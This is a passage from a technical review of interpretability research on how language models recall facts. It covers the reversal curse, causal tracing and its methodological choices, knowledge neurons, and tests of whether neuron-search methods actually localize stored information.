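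Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) suggest a different explanation in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sentences in both word orders about invented people like those in the original study, then tested whether it could get from a description to a name. For people whose training sentences put the name first, the model scored 0.3 out of 100 on open questions but chose the right name from four options 64.8% of the time. For people whose sentences put the description first, it scored 93.6 on open questions but only 26.8% on multiple choice, where guessing gives 25%. The model could therefore produce names it could not pick out of a list, so multiple choice isn't simply an easier test of the same ability.

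The likely reason is that the options contain names. A model that learned "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" can recall the description that goes with each name and compare it with the question. A model that learned the fact in the opposite order can't recall the description from the name. When Lin and colleagues had models write down the most relevant fact before choosing, the models began with a name in 70–100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. One model had seen the fact about Uriah Hawthorne and "Abyssal Melodies" only in sentences that put the description first. It wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer and chose Pendleton over Hawthorne.

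A model may therefore answer a reverse multiple-choice question correctly through ordinary forward recall, with the options acting as prompts. That would explain the multiple-choice results even if the model has no association in the reverse direction.

### Recall as a process inside one run

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J get from a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by" to the answer "Apple", and describes a three-step process.

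1. **The model enriches the subject.** In the early layers, the vector at the subject's last token picks up many attributes of the subject. The relation comes later in these prompts, so the model doesn't yet know which attribute it will need.
2. **The relation reaches the last position.** Attention carries information from words such as "is owned by" to the final token.
3. **Attention heads extract the answer.** In the upper layers, heads at the last position read the enriched subject vector and promote the attribute that fits the relation.

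To test the first step, they applied the logit lens to the subject's last token and took the 50 top-scoring tokens. They then measured the share of these that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rose through the layers to almost 50%. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". When they zeroed what the early MLP layers added at that position, ten layers at a time, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to the attention layers reduced it by less than 30%.

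For the second and third steps, they used attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen tokens over a range of layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject cut the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject tokens cut it by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers, so the relation evidently reaches the last position before the subject does. For 68.2% of prompts, attention in at least one layer promoted the model's eventual answer more than any other token at the last position. The MLP layers did this for 31.3%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector the heads read, so they were not just copying the most prominent token.

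On this account, recall involves MLP layers at one position and attention heads at another, many layers apart. The attention heads don't always just read out what the MLP layers store. In 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head themselves linked the subject to the answer. Nearly a third of prompts showed no clear extraction by attention, and the logit lens is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

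The first step may work differently in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that early MLP layers were important in GPT and Llama models, but that early attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based models.

### Several mechanisms that add up

In the three-step account, the heads select the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process, mainly in the model Pythia-2.8B. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", four kinds of component raise the score of "Italy" at the last position:

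- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country of" and promote many countries, such as Italy and Spain, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both and make both kinds of contribution.
- MLP layers at the last position promote many countries, again with little regard to the subject.

All of them raise the score of "Italy", so it ends up with the highest total. Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if it meets three conditions. Several components must each directly raise the score of the correct answer. They must differ in which other outputs they raise. And their contributions must add up on the correct answer, even if some of the components alone would rank a different answer first.

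They illustrate this with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant 1.5 is subtracted. For 12, the total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the model answers "true". For 8, it is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model answers "false". Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6, and no component contains a list of multiples of 6.

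The parts can be only loosely coordinated. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head still promotes "basketball", and the relation heads supply the missing constraint by promoting countries. If most recall works like this, the question of which component recalls the fact has no good answer. However, the evidence comes from a small set of handwritten prompts, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens.

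Both accounts suggest why the reversal curse occurs. Recall starts by enriching A and ends by extracting B, and Chughtai and colleagues argue that training on "A is B" strengthens only this path. Getting from B to A would require different computations, enriching B and extracting A. Chughtai and colleagues describe their evidence for this as indirect.

### Where the score and the process disagree

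A model can complete a prompt correctly without recalling the fact. It may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where the author was born, or because the name sounds Swedish. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined 1,209 prompts used by both Meng and colleagues and Geva and colleagues, all of which GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that the model likely relied on such shortcuts for 510 of the prompts, and that 365 involved facts that were probably too obscure for it to have memorized.

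They then built separate sets of prompts for exact recall, shortcuts and guesses, and ran causal tracing on each. For exact recall, they found the familiar pattern, in which MLP layers in the middle of the network play an important role. For shortcuts and guesses, late MLP layers at the last token mattered more. Averaging over all correct answers can therefore combine several processes under the name "recall".

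The process can also occur without counting toward any score on the prompt. For example, when a head promotes "basketball" in response to a question about Michael Jordan's country, it extracts a true fact that doesn't answer the question.

The three-step account is also hard to apply to failures, because it rests only on prompts that the models answered correctly. When GPT-5 completes the passage about Love and Money but can't name the bassist without it, enrichment may be poor, the relation may not reach the last position, or another name may outweigh the right one. "Recall failure" covers all of these, and traces of successful prompts don't show which is common.

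The two senses of recall differ more when a model thinks before answering. The three steps describe a single run that produces one token, but a model that thinks first does many runs and reads what it has written. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so some of the benefit comes from the extra computation alone. Real reasoning helped more, largely because the model wrote down related facts. When they gave the model a short list of those facts and turned thinking off, it kept most of the improvement. Someone tracing the final run would find much of the useful information in the prompt.

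A trace of one prompt also doesn't show whether the model can recall the fact from other prompts. It covers one wording, direction and format, while the four-question rule requires success on all its questions. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) followed 230 facts through the training of a 7-billion-parameter model, using six formats that included sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. The researchers reasoned that if all formats drew on the same stored fact, a model that could give it in one format should also give it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model still couldn't do this by the expected point in training. They also found that the model relies on partly different parameters for the same fact in different formats. Tracing how a model completes "The Space Needle is in the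 city of" is therefore weak evidence about how, or whether, it would answer a multiple-choice question about the same landmark.

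## What "localized" means in causal tracing

Many claims that a fact is "localized" in a model rest on causal traces of single prompts, which are limited evidence. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022, and Choe and colleagues describe it as a central framework for both interpreting and editing models. A researcher who traces a fact must choose how to hide the subject from the model, how many layers of clean activations to restore together, and how to score the result. These choices can change where the fact appears to be.

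### Three runs of one prompt

For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", the procedure goes as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The researcher saves all its activations and notes the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The", "Space", "Need" and "le") and then lets the model continue as usual. The words "is in the city of" stay intact, so the model can still tell that a city should follow, but it has lost most of the information about which one.
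3. In the restoration run, the researcher starts from the same noisy embeddings but overwrites the activations at one token and layer with the saved clean ones. All later computation proceeds without interference, mixing the restored activations with corrupted ones from everywhere else.

The researcher repeats the third run for each token at each layer, which takes 252 restorations for this nine-token prompt in GPT-J, and plots the results as a heat map. Because the noise is random, Meng and colleagues repeated the process ten times for each prompt, with new noise each time.

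Researchers also choose whether to restore the whole residual-stream vector at a position, which includes everything earlier layers have added, or only what the MLP layers or the attention layers add there. Claims about MLP layers come from restoring only what those layers add.

### Raw and fractional effects

Let p_clean, p_noised and p_restored be the probability of the correct answer in the three runs. The raw tracing effect of a place is

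raw effect = p_restored − p_noised

and the fractional tracing effect, which Hase and colleagues use, is

fractional effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

Meng and colleagues call the raw effect the "indirect effect" and the denominator of the second formula the "total effect". The fractional effect is 0 if restoring the activations does nothing and 1 if it brings back all the lost probability.

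In the Space Needle example, p_clean is 0.923 and p_noised is 0.001. Suppose that restoring the activations in one place raises the probability to 0.50. The raw effect is then 0.50 − 0.001 = 0.499, and the fractional effect is 0.499 / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.54.

The two measures can rank facts differently. For a fact with a lower clean probability of 0.270 and a noised probability of 0.085, a restoration that raises the probability to 0.185 has a raw effect of only 0.10, but its fractional effect is again 0.54. An average of raw effects therefore gives more weight to facts with high clean probabilities. Fractional effects avoid this, but they become erratic when the noise barely lowers the probability, because the denominator is close to zero.

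The fractional effects of different places can easily add up to far more than 1. Restoring the last layer's vector at the last token always gives a fractional effect of 1 by itself, since the model computes its output from that vector alone. A fractional effect of 0.54 at one place therefore does not mean that 54% of the fact is there and 46% is elsewhere.

### What Meng and colleagues found

Their main experiment used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, completes correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones. Restoring single residual-stream vectors had a large effect in two areas. One was the last layers at the last token, where a large effect is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("le" in the Space Needle prompt).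 The effect there peaked at layer 15, where restoring one vector raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed. They called these areas the "late site" and the "early site", and presented the early site as a new discovery.

They then restored the MLP and attention contributions separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored ten adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, for a window centred on layer 17. The attention effect reached only 1.6 points there and was larger at the last token of the prompt.

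"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" uses its causal tracing results to propose the localized factual association hypothesis, which places a fact in the middle MLP layers at the point where the model processes the subject's last token. The paper calls the activations there "decisive". It also conjectures that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, so "localized" here does not mean that each fact has its own layer. In a separate test, the paper edits the weights to confirm that facts are "indeed stored" in these MLP layers.

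Later summaries often drop these distinctions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says the work "pinpointed specific MLP blocks" as the primary site of knowledge storage. "Pinpointed" is too strong, because the MLP result came from windows of ten layers, about a fifth of the network.

### How the subject is hidden

Meng and colleagues set the noise at three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. Noise at one standard deviation damaged the answer so little that there was hardly anything to restore. They got similar maps, with smaller effects, from two other kinds of random noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still find the right answer when the noise is only slightly weaker than the original setting.

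An alternative to noise is to swap in another subject of the same kind, as in the earlier patching example with the Louvre and the Colosseum. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared the two methods on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 that almost disappeared when they swapped subjects instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

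Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, because the model never saw such inputs in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". Certain attention heads find the right name and copy it. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" on average. With noise added to the second "John", they attended almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda then restored a set of earlier heads that guide the copying. When the prompt had been corrupted by swapping a name, this fully recovered the model's preference for the right name. With noise, it recovered about half, so the noise had apparently disrupted the mechanism in ways that restoring those heads did not fix.

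That does not make the peak in the factual experiments an artefact, and Zhang and Nanda do not say it is. In arithmetic problems, swapping the numbers gave a peak up to four times *sharper* than noise did. The two methods also remove different information, which may explain some of the difference in the factual experiments. Noise hides everything about the Colosseum, including that it is a landmark, while a swap keeps whatever the two landmarks have in common.

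### How many layers to restore at once

Zhang and Nanda also restored MLP layers one at a time, using noise as in the original study, and found only a weak peak at layer 15. They then compared the effect of restoring several layers at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. At the peak, the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. They suggest that consecutive clean layers may keep corrupted information from entering along the way, or that the layers may do something together that none of them can do alone. In either case the effect belongs to the whole window, but a heat map that plots it at the central layer can easily make that layer look special.

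Window size can also move the peak. Hase and colleagues found the layer with the largest effect for each of 652 facts in GPT-J. As they made the windows smaller, these peaks moved towards the first and last layers. Windows near the first layer are cut short, so with ten-layer windows, the value plotted at layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the value at layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. This gives layer 5 an advantage over layers 1 to 4 that has nothing to do with the fact. Hase and colleagues used five-layer windows for their main results, half the size that Meng and colleagues used.

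### Averages and maxima

The early site is an average pattern, and individual facts can differ from it. In the original study, the best MLP window at any fixed place raised the answer's average probability from 8.5% to 15.0%. When Meng and colleagues instead took the best window for each prompt separately, the average was 23.6%, close to the clean value of 27.0%. Picking a maximum always inflates the result somewhat, but much of the gap probably arises because the best place differs between prompts. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, for example, the important token was "Windows", not the last one. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, "Electric" made little difference.

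At each layer, Hase and colleagues take the largest effect at any token, which reduces the heat map to a single curve across layers. This suits a question about layers, but a high value at layer 6 could come from the subject's last token for one fact and from a different token for another. Meng and colleagues instead average the effects at a fixed token, which understates the effect for facts like the one about Windows Media Player.

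### Probability or logit difference

Both formulas above use probabilities. Many researchers prefer the logit difference, which is the score the model gives the right answer minus the score it gives a particular wrong one, before the softmax. The relation between the two measures is far from a straight line. Suppose for simplicity that "Seattle" has only one competitor. If *d* is the logit difference, the probability of "Seattle" is

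p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A probability of 0.001 then corresponds to a logit difference of −6.9, and 0.923 to +2.5, so a full restoration covers a distance of 9.4. A place that restores half of this distance brings *d* to −2.2 and the probability to only 0.10, a fractional effect of about 0.11. To reach a probability of 0.50, a place would have to restore almost three quarters of the distance. Measuring effects in probability can therefore make a place that restores half the distance look unimportant, and it makes the strongest places stand out more.

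Zhang and Nanda's results fit this. They added up the MLP effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided by the corresponding sum for the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| How they corrupted the subject | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped in another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The original study corrupted the subject with noise and measured the effect in probability. Under that combination, the subject's last token matters more than its middle tokens. If the effect is measured in logit difference instead, the middle tokens matter more. The importance of the subject's last token, which is one of the three parts of the localization hypothesis, therefore depends partly on the metric.

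Measuring probability also hides components that work against the right answer. The noised probability of "Seattle" is 0.001, so restoring a component can lower it by at most 0.001, however strongly that component favors another city. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping subjects, measuring logit differences and restoring single layers as the first choice. Their experiments cover models with up to 6 billion parameters.

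### Which words to corrupt

In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) followed the original procedure on 1,207 factual statements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but added the noise to the words that express the relation instead of the subject. This considerably changed where the effects appeared. They were now associated with higher MLP layers and with middle and upper attention layers. The researchers conclude that models represent entities and relations separately, and that attention layers hold much of the knowledge about relations.

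The change in the map is important, but the conclusion about storage doesn't follow from it. If the noise covers "is in the city of", the tokens for the Space Needle are intact, and the model can collect information about it as usual. But the model lacks the information that the prompt asks for a city. Restoring activations then shows how that information reaches the end of the prompt, and in the three-step account of recall by Geva and colleagues, attention carries it there. In a prompt like this one, the relation also extends to the last token, where the model produces its answer, so we would expect a shift towards later layers.

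Zhang and Nanda saw something similar with John and Mary. When they corrupted the second "John", tracing missed most of the three heads that copy the answer. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. A trace tracks whatever information the corruption removed. For the triple (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle), adding noise to the subject gives one map and adding noise to the relation gives another, and neither is better evidence of where the triple is.

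### Different wordings of one fact

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, published in July 2026, Benz and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the prompt. They traced three sentences in GPT2-XL, all of which the model completes with "Paris":

- "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" traced to layer 12.
- "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" traced to layer 16.
- "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" traced to layer 20.

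The results for the Space Needle prompts varied in the same way, and tracing pointed to layers 18 and 14. For "Elon Musk was born in", it pointed to layer 7.

These are a few hand-picked examples, and Benz and colleagues say that the variation needs proper study. They also note that the results tended to fall in a similar region of the model. If each trace restored ten layers, as in the original study, the windows behind the three Eiffel Tower results would all include layers 16 and 17. The sentences also differ in content as well as style, since only the first explicitly asks for a city. Even so, the three sentences give three different layers for the Eiffel Tower fact, with no principled way to choose between them. Benz and colleagues conclude that tracing may not be suitable for locating knowledge at the level of a single layer.

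A larger experiment with newer models found that the peak layers differed systematically with how a rule was expressed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, traced 200 rules from mathematics and physics, each as a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical example. In GPT-J, the causal effect peaked at layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and at layers 13 to 15 for worked examples. Two Qwen models and Llama 3 showed the same order, though in Llama 3 the first peak came later, at layers 7 to 9.

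Wang and colleagues describe these as "layer-wise storage patterns". But a model must calculate to complete a worked example, so the later peak may show where it does the arithmetic rather than where it keeps the rule. The three forms also have different kinds of answer (an expression, a phrase and a number). The experiment is good evidence that the form of the prompt changes the trace, but much weaker evidence that the model stores each rule in two places.

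### What a tracing effect establishes

Suppose that restoring five MLP layers centred on layer 6 at the token "le" gives a fractional effect of 0.54. This supports the claim that, when the model runs this prompt with this kind of noise on the subject, restoring the clean activations at this location is enough to recover about half of the lost probability of "Seattle". The result covers one prompt, or the average over one set of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results do not extend beyond the prompts tested. Three stronger claims need further evidence.

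Restoring a vector at layer 6 and recovering the answer doesn't show that the weights at layer 6 store the fact. A residual-stream vector includes the outputs of every earlier layer, so its effect is weak evidence about the layer where the researcher restores it. Restoring the vector at the end of the network recovers the answer completely, but this doesn't show that the last layer stores all facts. Restoring only MLP outputs narrows down the source, but those outputs depend on clean inputs from earlier layers, so an MLP layer could be passing on information in a new form instead of supplying it.

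Meng and colleagues ran one experiment that bears directly on this problem. They restored a clean vector at the subject's last token, but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so that these layers could not respond to the restored vector. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one in higher layers kept most of its effect. Freezing attention in the same way made no comparable difference. So the early vectors are not enough on their own, and the MLP layers above them have to process the subject first. This is the best evidence from tracing that the MLP layers contribute something of their own. But it still applies to a range of layers, and the frozen outputs may push the model away from the answer because they were computed from a noisy subject.

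The second claim is that the place is *necessary*. Tracing tests only sufficiency, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) points out that redundancy can make a sufficient place unnecessary. Tracing can also miss necessary parts that work only in combination. Single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL have negligible effects, which might mean that the layers work only in combination or just that each contributes little. Tracing one layer at a time cannot distinguish these explanations.

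The third is that the place is *unique*. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that even when a patch works, the model may also represent the same feature elsewhere. Hase and colleagues checked how often tracing effects in GPT-J are concentrated. They counted a fact's effects as concentrated if at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts, about 11%, qualified.

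Mixture-of-experts models raise the same issue at a finer scale, because each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) picked the strongest layer on one set of facts and tested it on another, to guard against a chance peak. In a Qwen3 model, layer 44 remained the strongest on the new facts, and one expert in that layer had a specific effect that a comparable expert did not. In Mixtral, layer 19 was the strongest on the first set, but layer 21 did slightly better on the second (0.496 against 0.457). No single expert explained the Mixtral result, although the full group that the router had selected did. How finely a fact can be localized, even in the tracing sense, seems to vary from model to model.

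### The case for the method

Tracing is still informative. A tracing effect shows that the later layers can turn the restored activations into the right answer, whereas a probe can detect information that the model never uses. The procedure could also have failed to find the early site. If the subject's information had moved to the end of the prompt in the first few layers, restoring the middle layers at the subject would have had no effect.

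The broad pattern has also held up well. Meng and colleagues found it in models ranging from 334 million to 20 billion parameters, although the peak layer differed between them. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, although their main results count against using it to choose which layer to edit.

The strongest support comes from tests that do not share tracing's weaknesses. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced facts in four models, including masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, carried mainly by MLP layers, and a late site dominated by attention. A separate gradient-based method identified the same early site, as did knocking out MLP layers, which tests whether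 they are necessary, something tracing does not do. However, the effects in the masked diffusion models were weaker and more spread out, and two of the models also showed some early contribution from attention.

At least in many of the models studied, tracing and these other tests agree well enough on a region, the early and middle MLP layers at the end of the subject, to share the name "localization" by Bridgman's standard. But tracing does not reliably identify the same single layer when the wording of the prompt changes.

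## What "localized" means for neurons and sets of parameters

Causal tracing can at best narrow a fact down to a range of layers. Some researchers make much finer claims, such as that a fact is localized in four neurons, or in a small set of neurons and attention heads. They get these results by searching all of a model's neurons for those that meet some criterion, so the meaning of "localized" depends on that criterion.

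### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in total. For the triple (Ireland, capital, Dublin), a typical prompt is "The capital of Ireland is ___". Each neuron gets an attribution score for its contribution to the probability of "Dublin":

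Attr(w) = w̄ × ∫₀¹ [∂P(αw̄) / ∂w] dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation at the blank, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is a fraction α of its normal value. As written, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in the right answer's probability when the neuron's activation is set to zero. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps.

They then apply two filters. The first keeps only neurons whose score is more than 20% of the highest score for that prompt. The second compares about nine wordings of the same fact and keeps the neurons shared by at least 70% of them, since neurons that deal with grammar or word choice should vary between wordings. For each relation, they adjust the 70% threshold in steps of five points until its facts have two to five neurons on average.

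The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact. The procedure fixed the range of this average in advance, so the figure is not a discovery about BERT.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. The percentages are relative, so a 29% reduction would lower a probability of 0.50 for "Dublin" to about 0.35, and "Dublin" might well remain the top answer. The direction of the effect is unsurprising because the attribution score selects neurons that raise the answer's probability.

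A test on text from the web is more independent. The neurons for the Dublin fact responded strongly to "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" (an average activation of 5.77) and much less to a sentence that names both places but only calls Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland (1.27).

The neurons are only partly specific to one fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Some of a fact's neurons may therefore represent the relation, such as "capital of". When Dai and colleagues tried to rewrite facts by changing the output vectors of about four neurons, the model gave the new answer 34.4% of the time, whereas the same change to random neurons never worked.

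### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the search to grammatical agreement rather than facts. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun, and looked for BERT neurons behind the right choice. One neuron appeared in the results for 93% of the noun pairings with "this" and 75% of the pairings with "that". Another appeared for every pairing with "these" or "those".

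The plural neuron seems to affect more than those two words. Zeroing it made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely before a noun. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that tends to appear with plurals but can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words occur together rather than a grammatical rule.

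The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons and scored similarly on several measures of localization. But zeroing them rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected set of sentences, accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%. Facts can be just as hard to change by editing neurons. Niu and colleagues cite tests on two larger models in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

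They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" and that these do not amount to knowledge. The grammar result alone can't support this conclusion, because a model could keep both facts and grammar in its MLP layers. But it does show that finding a neuron with this search is no evidence that the neuron's role is factual. Removing the neurons has only a small effect on the model's choices, which is a stronger objection to calling them the location of a fact. If they were necessary in the ordinary sense, removing them should usually change the answer.

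### Different neurons for different wordings

The second filter in the original search discards neurons that vary between wordings, so the survivors look consistent whatever the model does. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured how much varies without it. They found neurons separately for each wording of a fact and computed a consistency score:

consistency = (neurons found for at least two wordings) / (neurons found for any wording)

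Suppose three wordings give neurons {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {6, 7}. Only one of the seven neurons, neuron 3, appears twice, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14.

With a fixed cut-off, three different search methods all classified 77% of the facts in LLaMA3-8b as inconsistent, compared with 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but consistency was low throughout. Even the facts classified as consistent in LLaMA3-8b had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.19, barely better than the example above.

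Editing gave similar results. In LLaMA3-8b, Chen and colleagues zeroed the weights of the neurons they had found for one wording of a fact. For inconsistent facts, the erasure scored 0.34 out of 1 on that wording but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, it scored 0.28 on that wording and 0.30 on the others. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on ordinary text.

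Chen and colleagues conclude that for most facts the neurons are specific to the query rather than the fact. They also found that weakening the strongest attention scores for a query lowered the activations of its neurons, and suggest that attention selects which neurons to use. But erasure worked poorly even on the wording used to find the neurons, so the search probably misses much of what matters. If a fact depends on a broad set of neurons and each search finds only a few of them, different wordings could turn up different neurons even if the model doesn't store the fact separately for each wording.

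### Testing a search against a known answer

None of these experiments had a known correct set of neurons to compare their results with. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created one by planting information in known places, in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They took sentences that their models could not have seen in training, defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they chose a random 0.1% or 1% of the output vectors in the MLP layers and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then checked how many of the corresponding neurons each search method found.

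Their second test used text the models memorized in normal training, including quotations, poems and software licences. No one knows where a model keeps these, so the researchers removed the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the text the model could still reproduce. Removing the neurons chosen by a good method should make the model worse at reproducing the target text but not other memorized texts.

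The table gives results for GPT2-XL. The first column is for the test in which 0.1% of neurons were planted and each method selected 0.1%. The other two columns give the loss of accuracy after removing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the first.

| Search method | Planted neurons found | Loss on target text | Loss on other texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete (learns which neurons to keep, nearly all-or-nothing) | 47.5% | 57.1% | 4.8% |
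| Slimming (learns a weight for each neuron) | 35.4% | 57.8% | 6.4% |
| Zero-out (removes one neuron at a time) | 14.3% | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| Integrated gradients (the knowledge-neuron method) | 13.8% | 40.8% | 3.4% |
| Size of activation | 7.5% | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every method did far better than chance, including the one used to find knowledge neurons. But that method missed 86% of the planted neurons in this model, and the best method missed over half. Methods that learn about many neurons together did better than those that score each one separately. Chang and colleagues note that the effect of removing single neurons does not reliably predict the effect of removing many.

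The sets are also much larger than four neurons. In GPT2-XL, 0.5% of each layer is 32 neurons, or 1,504 over 47 layers. In a separate comparison, Chang and colleagues removed about 300 neurons, either spread over those 47 layers or all from one layer. Removing them all from one layer erased less of the target text than spreading the removals did, except in the first layer, where it also badly damaged other texts.

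All the methods had trouble finding neurons specific to one text. Removing the neurons identified for one postal address also harmed recall of other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the search was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

Both tests concern passages memorized nearly word for word. Chang and colleagues distinguish this from knowing a fact, which can be expressed in many ways. Planted information may also differ from anything a model learns normally, since ordinary training changes all the weights at once.

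### One fact in one question format

Elhelo and colleagues make the most specific claim of this kind, that a model has separate sets of components for the same fact in different question formats. Part of their evidence is the training experiment described earlier. If all formats draw on one store, each fact should meet the condition

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E(f, t) is the point in training when fact f first appears in format t, E(f, other formats) is when it first appears in any other format, and E(t) is when the model becomes competent in format t. For example, if a model can complete "The capital city of France is" from step 70,000 and becomes competent at open questions at step 85,000, it should be able to answer an open question about France's capital by step 85,000.

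In that experiment, 47.9% of the 1,031 testable pairs of a fact and a format failed this condition. A model with 32 billion parameters had a failure rate of 50.3%, or 33.5% under a stricter standard for what counts as retrieving a fact.

A single store could still produce many of these failures. Elhelo and colleagues count a model as competent in a format once it retrieves 25% of the facts. At that point, it may still be learning to use the format for the other 75%. A fact can also be stored strongly enough for one format but too weakly for another. Facts that the model had retrieved in a multiple-choice format often failed to appear in formats where it had to produce the answer, and the researchers suggest that choosing between options takes less knowledge of the fact.

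The other part of the evidence comes from inside the model. For each fact and format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, which is a list that marks every MLP neuron and attention head as selected or not. Training adjusted the mask to meet four goals:

- **Necessity.** Zeroing the selected components should reduce the model to guessing on this fact in this format.
- **Sufficiency.** When placeholder letters such as "xx" replace the subject, restoring the selected components' normal activations should bring the answer back.
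- **Specificity.** Neither intervention should affect other facts in the same format, or the same fact in other formats.
- **Sparsity.** The mask should select as few components as possible.

They then tested the masks on wordings and facts they had not used in training. In OLMo-2-7B, with facts about countries' official languages, zeroing the selected components reduced accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when placeholders hid the subject. Results were similar for other models and kinds of fact. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, accuracy on the target fell by 10% to 93%, while accuracy on the other formats and facts changed by at most 2%.

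### Can a search for separate parts show that a model keeps them separate?

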